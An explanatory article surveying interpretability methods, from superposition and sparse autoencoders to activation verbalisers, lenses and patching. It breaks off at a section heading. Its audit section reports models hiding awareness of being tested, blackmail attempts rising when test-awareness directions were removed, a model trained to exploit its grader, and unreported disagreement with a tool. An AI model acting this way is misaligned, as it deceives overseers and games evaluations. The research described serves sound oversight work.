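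A score may be low because GPT-4 missed a pattern that a better explainer would find, because the passages didn't show the pattern, or because the neuron has no short description. In 2023 most researchers favoured the last possibility, partly because a theory already explained why neurons would lack short descriptions.

### Three features in two dimensions

The theory grew out of work on image models. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in Google's image classifier InceptionV1 that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. They also described a car feature that seemed to be spread across neurons for dogs. They attributed both to superposition, in which features outnumber the neurons they share.

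The smallest example has two neurons and three features, A, B and C. Give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network represents a set of features by adding up their directions. Taking the dot product of a feature's direction with the sum reads that feature back.

| Features present | The two activations | Readings of A, B, C |
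|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5s in the first row are interference, which arises because the directions aren't perpendicular. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them and leaves the correct values, 1, 0, 0. When A and B are both present, the ReLU leaves 0.5 for each, half the true strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel, leaving 0 for each.

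The usefulness of superposition depends on how often features occur together. If each of three features is present in 1% of inputs, independently, then two or more coincide in about 3 inputs out of 10,000, so the network can represent the third feature with very little interference. If each is present in half of all inputs, two or more coincide in half of all inputs. Superposition therefore only makes sense for sparse features, which are usually absent. Most things a text could be about meet this condition, because they are absent from most texts.

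In the example, the first neuron is positive for A and negative for both B and C, while the second is positive for B and negative for C. Neither responds to only one of the three, which is how superposition would produce polysemantic neurons.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, as the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. For example, two features in a two-dimensional space could have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both features activate the first neuron, but their directions are perpendicular, so they don't interfere, and there are no more features than dimensions. The network has stored its features in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. According to the post, neurons can also appear polysemantic when representations are nonlinear, or when they are compositional and don't consist of separate features.

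In small networks trained on artificial data, researchers can observe superposition directly because they made the features themselves and can count them. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives another reason the features might be hard to recover, even if they exist. In theoretical models, recovering every combination of active features with one linear map needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations works with a width that grows only in proportion to that number. A network could therefore hold more features than a linear probe could reliably read.

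### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It turns an activation vector h into a long list f of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts all four sets of weights to minimise

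L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

with the columns held to length one. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. For Llama-3.1-8B, a dictionary of 131,072 features has 32 times as many entries as the residual stream, and its encoder and decoder together have about a billion weights. That is an eighth as many as the model it is meant to explain, for one layer.

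Researchers interpret a feature the same way they interpret a neuron. They look at the texts on which fᵢ is highest, have a language model write and score a description, and check which output tokens the feature's direction promotes. The labels also have the same weaknesses. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide for lay readers, notes that a feature labelled "God" might turn out to activate on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

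The three-feature example shows some of what can go wrong in training. If the autoencoder has the right dictionary and only A is present, the loss with λ = 0.2 is (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which is lowest at f = 0.9 rather than 1. The penalty therefore makes every feature look weaker than it is.

Suppose next that A and B often occur together and that the dictionary has an unused fourth entry. Rebuilding the pair from A and B incurs a penalty of 0.4, while a single entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87) rebuilds it just as well with a penalty of 0.2. Training therefore favours a feature for the combination, even though the network in the example has no such feature.

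In practice, a general feature in a learned dictionary often fails to activate in particular cases because a more specific feature activates instead. For instance, a feature for words beginning with "s" may not activate on "short" because "short" has its own feature. Barez and colleagues list this problem, called absorption, among the known failures, along with duplicated features and dead features that never activate.

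The error h − ĥ is the part of the activation that no feature accounts for. To measure how much it matters, researchers feed ĥ back into the language model in place of h. In 2024 OpenAI did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, and performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Even if every feature had a perfect label, an explanation built from the dictionary would leave out whatever the model does with the error.

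### Testing the dictionaries

If a dictionary lists the features a model really uses, training a new dictionary on the same activations should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights, and matched the features of the two dictionaries by direction. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of features had a counterpart in the other dictionary. They saw the same instability in three language models and several autoencoder designs. They concluded that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete or universal list of what the model uses.

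Another 2025 test used sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Their features scored about as well on automated explanation as features from the trained versions of the transformers. One suggested reason is that text is itself made of sparse ingredients, such as particular words, and a random network passes much of this structure along. The random ELMo layers in Voita and Titov's control also passed along structure from their input. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but an average interpretability score doesn't show how many, so a fair test of a dictionary needs a random network as a baseline.

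To test whether sparse autoencoders are useful in practice, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained probes on their features and compared them with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which a good sparse autoencoder ought to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The feature-based probes did better on some datasets. But when the researchers used a validation set to choose the best probe each time, adding feature-based probes to the pool gave no consistent improvement.

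The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe did almost perfectly, even on new kinds of data, while probes limited to a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on the new data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply that dictionaries are the wrong tool for detecting known properties. A probe can learn directly from labelled examples of harmful requests, while a dictionary is trained without those labels. Dictionaries are more useful for finding patterns that nobody thought to label. This is a reasonable defence against the probe results, but it helps less with the differences between seeds, because a pattern that appears in one dictionary and not in the next needs separate confirmation before anyone relies on it.

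Later designs fix some of the faults. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest features for each input, so it doesn't shrink them. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested dictionaries, in which a small group of entries must reconstruct the activations on its own and larger groups add detail. This discourages specific features from absorbing general ones. But fixing one fault can worsen another. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries depend more on the random seed than the older kind, even at equal sparsity.

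One argument for sparse autoencoders remained, which was that individual neurons seemed harder to interpret than the learned features. The forum post *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* reports this finding from researchers who scaled up the method and checked both.

### The case that neurons were legible all along

Cammarata, who had worked on both *Zoom In* and the 2023 scoring project, withdrew that argument on 15 October 2026. By then he was at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition, including his own.

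He begins with the neuron for cats and cars, which he now thinks detects V shapes. A cat's face has a V shape, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

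Cammarata's retraining experiments are stronger evidence than any single neuron. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should pack more unrelated things together because it has less room. He reports that the smaller networks instead had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has a neuron for each.

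For language models, he offers an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Its unit is the pole, one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with both strong positive and strong negative activations counts as two. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

He attributes the offshoots to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron that detected "iy" early in training grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think the combination arbitrary, although each step was small.

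Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, since a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. They also depend on what counts as one job, for instance whether the same idiom in two languages is one job or two. The tool made mistakes as well. It assessed each neuron by the preceding text only, so it recorded "unrelated" jobs for the Titanic neuron in places where the next word was "boat". In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations, but he describes these samples as relatively small.

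The widely reported jump from 1.7% to 90% compares different models by different standards. The blogger thezvi objects to this in *I Can See Everything* but still judges the work important. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with current tools and found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the difference from 1.7%. A looser standard might explain it, because a neuron can more easily have one main meaning than a description that predicts its activations token by token.

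Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a similar complaint. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture. He thought the essay defined "a single meaning" too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic.

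This objection is the hardest to answer by looking at more neurons, because a determined reader can find something in common between almost any two things. Sometimes the common element is real. Cammarata found a neuron that fired on "pr" and also on strings of Base64, a way of encoding data as text. When he decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words. But "do it yourself" and "iy" share a history rather than a property, and whether that makes them one meaning is a matter of definition. A better test is whether a short description predicts how the neuron responds to text the describer hasn't seen.

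### Describing neurons well enough to predict them

Goodfire's companion paper, by Tigges and colleagues, applied such tests in November 2026 to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top 3% or the bottom 3% of its range.

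Next they grouped each neuron's strong activations by cause and effect instead of by topic. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used the neuron's output, and they called each cluster of similar traces a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, a separate judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the comparison was with random text, and it is easy to tell passages about Colorado from random ones.

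In a harder test, the judge's guesses replaced the neuron's real activations on each token where the neuron was strongly active. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which suggests that the agents had understood what activates those neurons. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

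Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what a neuron's output vector contributes in a given context. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result does not rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts in different contexts.

These figures answer different questions:

| Who | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
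|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose description predicts activations well | 1.7% |
| Hindustan Times, on Cammarata | 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata | Poles in Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled contributions to the residual stream | Two unrelated concepts added at once | about 1% or less |

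Neurons still look mixed under a different way of counting. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) divides neurons' activity among archetypes (recurring situations, such as a tipping point), topics and languages. By that measure, few neurons specialise in one of the three, and most take part in many patterns of all three kinds. The disagreement with Cammarata is partly about what to count. A neuron that responds to tipping points will respond to them in some topic and some language, so this method assigns part of its activity to each category. But the method also counts weak activity, which Goodfire's researchers largely set aside. It isn't obvious that weak activity should be set aside, since removing the weakest 92.2% of activations did reduce the model's performance somewhat.

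Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a behaviour may be spread over several of them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) used ten million prompts to search Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel when the previous word is "an".

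The researchers measured the six neurons' importance by how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, a very large shift. When the researchers kept those six and four neurons that are always active, but removed every other feed-forward neuron in those six layers, the divergence was only 0.053. So the six are necessary and nearly sufficient for this small job, at least within those layers.

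Facts seem to be spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented something related to the fact.

In practice, neurons now look much like dictionary features, and using them doesn't require training a dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is roughly how dictionary features performed.

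Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron that responds to pointed objects could have a quite different role when it fires together with one that responds to socks. The same concern applies to learned features. The strongest results so far describe neurons one at a time and in their most active range, so they don't resolve this concern.

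### How the activation function affects legibility

All of these methods infer a neuron's role from its activations. One could also try to read it from the weights. The textbook neuron computes a = σ(w · x + b), so it seems that the inputs with the highest w · x should be the ones that activate it most. This holds only if σ never decreases. GELU, the function used in GPT-2, does decrease over part of its range:

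| w · x + b | GELU |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.75 | −0.17 |
| −3 | −0.004 |

GELU has its lowest point near −0.75, as Oskin notes. Below that point, a lower weighted sum produces a higher activation, so an input at −3 has a higher activation than one at −0.75. If a neuron is inactive most of the time, many of its inputs can fall in this reversed range. SiLU, the function in Llama, has the same dip, with its lowest point near −1.28. Llama's neurons also multiply SiLU's output by a second factor, which can change the order of inputs further.

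Oskin trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 with GELU, then others that differed only in the activation function of their feed-forward neurons. With GELU, the weights correctly predicted 58.9% of the eight inputs that drive a neuron most, 37 times better than chance. Agreement fell for lower-ranked inputs and eventually became worse than chance, as one would expect if the order is partly reversed. With sigmoid or softplus, two functions that always increase, agreement stayed as high as the method allows across the whole ranking, but neurons that use these functions are never completely off. ReLU, which is flat below zero, made the neurons more legible but the model somewhat less accurate.

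Choosing the network with the highest legibility score can mean choosing one that trained badly. Oskin trained the GELU model with eight random seeds, and three of the runs failed, with clearly worse predictions than the other five. On his measure of how well the weights identify a neuron's inputs, the five good models scored between 33.6 and 38.4, and the three failed ones scored between 40.7 and 49.2. The failed models were easier to read because they represented less, and their early layers had less than half as much variety in their activations as those of the good models.

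## Translating activations into words

Labelling a neuron or a dictionary feature takes many example texts. Other methods turn a single activation vector into words. The simplest methods reuse the model's own output layer to produce a list of tokens. The most elaborate train a second language model to write a paragraph, which is much easier to read but more likely to include words that don't come from the activation.

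### Applying the output layer early

The logit lens takes the model's last step, normalizing the residual stream and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W, and applies it at an earlier layer l:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W norm(hₗ))

The logit lens takes the tokens with the highest scores as its reading of the activation. This assumes that a direction which stands for "spider" in the last layer also stands for "spider" in layer l. That is roughly true near the end of the network, because few blocks remain to change the representation, but it may be false in earlier layers. Suppose the stream has only two entries, and the output layer scores "spider" by the first and "web" by the second. Suppose also that the middle layers store "spider" in the second entry, and later blocks move it to the first. A middle-layer activation of (0, 3) then represents a spider, but the logit lens gives "web".

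The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, trained to match the lens's predictions to the model's final ones. But the final prediction for the legs question is "8", so training favours a map that produces "8" over one that produces the intermediate step, "spider". Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip to the output on such prompts, which made it less useful to them than the plain logit lens.

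Their own method, the Jacobian lens, relies on cause and effect. It measures how the final layer's stream changes when the activation at layer l changes slightly:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W norm(Jₗhₗ))

The number in row i and column j of Jₗ is how much entry i of the final stream rises, on average, per small increase in entry j at layer l. The average covers a thousand prompts, every token t in them, and every token t′ from t onwards. For Llama-3.1-8B, this would give one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix per layer. In the two-entry example, raising the second entry in the middle raises the first entry at the end, so J swaps the two entries. It turns the activation (0, 3) into (3, 0), and the reading is "spider". If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

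In the legs question, strengthening "spider" raises the score for "8", but in a prompt about bites or cobwebs it would raise the scores for other words. Averaging over many contexts mostly removes these prompt-specific effects and leaves a general tendency to output "spider" at some point. The drawback is that the lens describes an average prompt, and only to a linear approximation.

### From spider to ant

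In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens read the unspoken "spider" from the middle layers during the legs question. Gurnee and colleagues then used the same lens to alter the activation. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer (a row of WJₗ). They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

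The columns of V are the two directions. Its pseudoinverse, V⁺, recovers the amount of each direction in the activation, and σ swaps the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 and 5, and everything perpendicular to both directions stays the same. Making this swap at every token changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept for a random alternative from the same category made the matching answer rank first in 70% of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This swap took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer. That suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8", and that the swap does not simply insert the answer, as it would if the "spider" direction contained some "8".

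A word can appear in the lens without the model using it for the task at hand. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. Claude wrapped lines of text at about the right width while no number appeared in the lens, and numbers appeared once someone asked how long the lines were. An auditor therefore can't assume that the model is ignoring a concept that doesn't appear in the lens.

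The readings are coherent only between about 38% and 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones just give the next token. The early layers might hold nothing of this kind, or the lens might fail there. To test whether the model itself changes at 38%, the researchers fed it a blend of two country names' embeddings in varying proportions. The activation shifted smoothly with the blend in the early layers, but from about 38% onwards it stayed close to one country or the other. This test didn't use the lens, so it is some evidence that the boundary is a property of the model rather than of the lens.

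Even in the middle layers, the lens never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. It also has directions only for single tokens, so a concept whose name takes several tokens has no direction of its own. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to fill that gap by deriving a direction from the text of each candidate phrase and ranking the candidates against the activation, but someone still has to propose the candidates.

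### Training a model to write the description

A language model can describe an activation in sentences. The simplest way is to give it a prompt such as "Describe the following: X", replace the residual stream at X with the saved activation, and let the model continue the text. Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, works roughly like this and needs no training. It assumes the model can already interpret an activation in a place where such a vector would never normally occur.

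Activation verbalisers are models trained to translate activations into words. In LatentQA, researchers save activations from conversations that follow a given instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, and train a model to answer questions about those activations. The instruction determines the right answers. Activation oracles extend this method to several training tasks and to arbitrary questions. Both methods need labelled answers, so they can be trained only on properties that someone already knows how to label.

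Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid labels by training two models together at Anthropic. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z of at most about 500 tokens. The reconstructor gets only the description and has to produce the activation again. Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

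where R is the reconstructor. The score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/L₀, where L₀ is the error from guessing the average activation every time. At a score of 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of what that guess would give.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer under study. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of text snippets, asking it to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each snippet. They trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the matching activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This training gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that helped the reconstructor recover the activation, and the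 score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score went up. To look for hidden codes in the later models, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

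They also ran five tests in which they could expect the activation to hold certain information, such as a user's occupation. Results improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 verbaliser's score rose from 83% to 86%.

The descriptions contain many false statements, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description generally hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. These findings concern statements about the text, which a reader can check directly,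 unlike statements about the model's reasoning.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these autoencoders before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They guessed that some training prompts had been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language, and later found such examples in the training data.

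In another test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each learned feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

The finding in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that drew the most attention concerns whether Claude recognises when it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if the description of any one token's activations indicated an evaluation. By that measure, Claude showed awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, although it never said so, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark.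 The figure for real use of claude.ai was below 1%. These percentages don't measure how strongly Claude believed it was being tested, and sampling 100 tokens would probably have raised them. In a scenario where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which Claude openly said it was being tested, partly because 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long response.

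Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a similar blackmail scenario with Sonnet 4.5. Before the model had written anything, the readings included "leverage", "blackmail", "fake" and "fictional". To check whether suspicion of a test affected the model's behaviour, they removed the directions for 28 tokens related to testing. Explicit statements that the scenario was a test fell from 71% of responses to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180. In most responses, though, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so suspicion of a test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

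In a separate exercise, AI auditors investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, auditors with an autoencoder identified this motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

An activation at the end of a passage contains a lot of information about the passage. A verbaliser could use it to reconstruct roughly what the text said, then comment on the text as any competent reader might. The description would be fluent and often correct, but would reveal nothing about what the target model did with the text. The verbaliser is also a language model, so its own knowledge can influence the answer.

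In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the questions from existing tests and the input text, but no activations. It did at least as well as the verbalisers. They also trained a separate model to convert activations back into text, and had a language model answer from the recovered text. A verbaliser that does no better than this may also be recovering the text internally and answering from it. Verbalisers may still read more than the text, but those tests can't show whether they do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model with the full text would probably do well on their five tests too.

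Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested oracles on questions an auditor might ask. When a logic puzzle lacked a key piece of information, the oracle could not identify what was confusing the target model. It was better at explaining why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning, but when the researchers edited the text, the results suggested that it had mostly been repeating nearby keywords. They also asked about topics censored in Chinese models. The oracle was made from one of those models, Qwen, which already contained the facts, and according to their post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, it answered more readily with no activations at all. The oracles did show real signal on narrower tasks, such as detecting a slight artificial change to the activations before it affected the text. Jakkli and colleagues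 think the faults look fixable. A first attempt to fix them, by Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, made oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

The best replies test whether an oracle can recover a fact that the text doesn't contain. *Activation Oracles*, in which Karvonen and colleagues introduced the oracles, reports that the oracles recovered biographical facts and harmful tendencies that further training had put into a model, though the input never mentioned them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) used a secret word that never occurs in the text, so an oracle that merely rebuilt the text would get it wrong. All four oracles beat the 1 in 20 success rate measured without activations.

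Natural language autoencoders have passed a similar test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. Verbalisers trained only on the original models named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. A reader might guess the word from the hints alone, so the verbalisers should be compared with a reader who sees only the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) came closer to removing the text's contribution by describing the difference between the altered model's activation and the original's. When both models read the same text, the subtraction cancels whatever they represent in the same way. This method recovered the secret word for most of the altered models.

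Verbalisers can therefore recover information that isn't in the text, but this doesn't show how much of a typical description comes from that information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a finding by Anurin that the publicly released autoencoders largely summarise their input. A reconstructor for one model could use descriptions written for another, though this lost the equivalent of 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The loss should be larger if the descriptions mainly recorded one model's internal processing, although two models may also process a text in much the same way.

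Summaries work so well because the reconstructor is built from the target model, so when it reads a good summary of a text, its activations tend to resemble those from the text itself. A description can be good enough to pick out an activation without explaining it, a distinction that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes in its title. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges claims one at a time, using stories and marketplace scenes generated from templates so that the researchers know exactly what each activation should contain. Even this doesn't test whether a description matches what the model goes on to compute.

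These objections weaken some of Anthropic's results more than others. A verbaliser copied from Claude could recognise the format of SWE-bench even if Claude had not done so while solving the problem. The researchers tried to confirm their measure by comparing tests with real use and by rewriting tests to be more realistic, but both checks change the text. Their third check is better because it changes Claude's activations instead. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations when they added a direction for "this is a test" and fell when they subtracted it.

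In the auditing exercise, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have supplied the hidden motive from its own weights. That would still help an auditor, but it wouldn't show that the activation contained the motive. The Russian case has the strongest support, because the faulty training data existed even if the verbaliser had the same fixation as Claude instead of detecting it.

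A description that omits a concept is even weaker evidence about what the activations contain. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that could no longer name a concept after further training on it. A probe could still find the concept inside the oracle, and the oracle was usually confident in its wrong answer.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

Studying a production model has advantages over studying an open-weight substitute. The behaviour is what users would have encountered, and the developer can search the training data for its cause, as in the Russian case. But without Claude's weights, outsiders can't rerun the spider swap in Sonnet 4.5, check where its readings become coherent, or apply a text-only control to the transcripts behind the 16% and 26%. Even access to the finished model may not be enough. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when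 the prompt hinted at a reward for them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the behaviour doesn't seem to reproduce through the public interface.

Anthropic released its training code, along with trained autoencoders for several open models, which let Anurin test them. For the Jacobian lens, one programmer wrote *JLence* from the published description and ran it on Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion weights. He or she confirmed its Jacobians to within about 1–2% by direct measurement.

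Anthropic also invited expert comments on the lens paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they wrote their comment during several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the paper, and that the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

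## Changing activations and tracing circuits

Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside Claude was an intervention, a change to an activation partway through a run. Researchers also use interventions to find the components behind a behaviour, but the results can mislead. Removing an important component may leave the behaviour unchanged, and changing an activation may alter the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

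### Removing, copying and adding activations

Ablation is the crudest intervention. To ablate an attention head, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the head's output before it reaches the next block, and compares the final scores with those from an unmodified run. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. But zero has no special role in the network, and later blocks may depend on a head simply because it adds nearly the same vector on every prompt. Mean ablation therefore uses the head's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another text.

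In activation patching, the researcher chooses that other text so that it differs from the prompt in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
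3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

The usual measure is the logit difference, LD, which here is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The patching score rescales it:

score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose LD is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and copying the output of one feed-forward block raises it to 2. The score is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so copying this one activation restores three quarters of the difference. Repeating the third run for every component gives a map of where the model handles the landmark.

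Activation patching can only locate components that handle what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" are both English sentences about where a landmark is, so patching between them can't find the components that handle English or recognise a question about location. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and its Italian translation would test for language instead.

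The choice of measure also matters. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so both papers prefer logit differences. But logit differences can also mislead. In the corrupted run the model strongly favours "Rome", so a patch that merely damages the model and flattens its predictions will lower the logit for "Rome" and look partly successful.

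Steering adds a vector to the activations, usually at many tokens:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is a direction, such as the difference of means from a probing study, and α is a strength the researcher picks. A variant amplifies signals the model already produces. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found attention heads whose outputs the logit lens decodes into words like "Python". They amplified these heads while the model was writing JavaScript. A small boost had no effect, a moderate one made the model write Python 90% of the time, and a large one made it repeat "Python Python". So the signal can set the language, but the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on it without amplification.

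### When removing a part changes nothing

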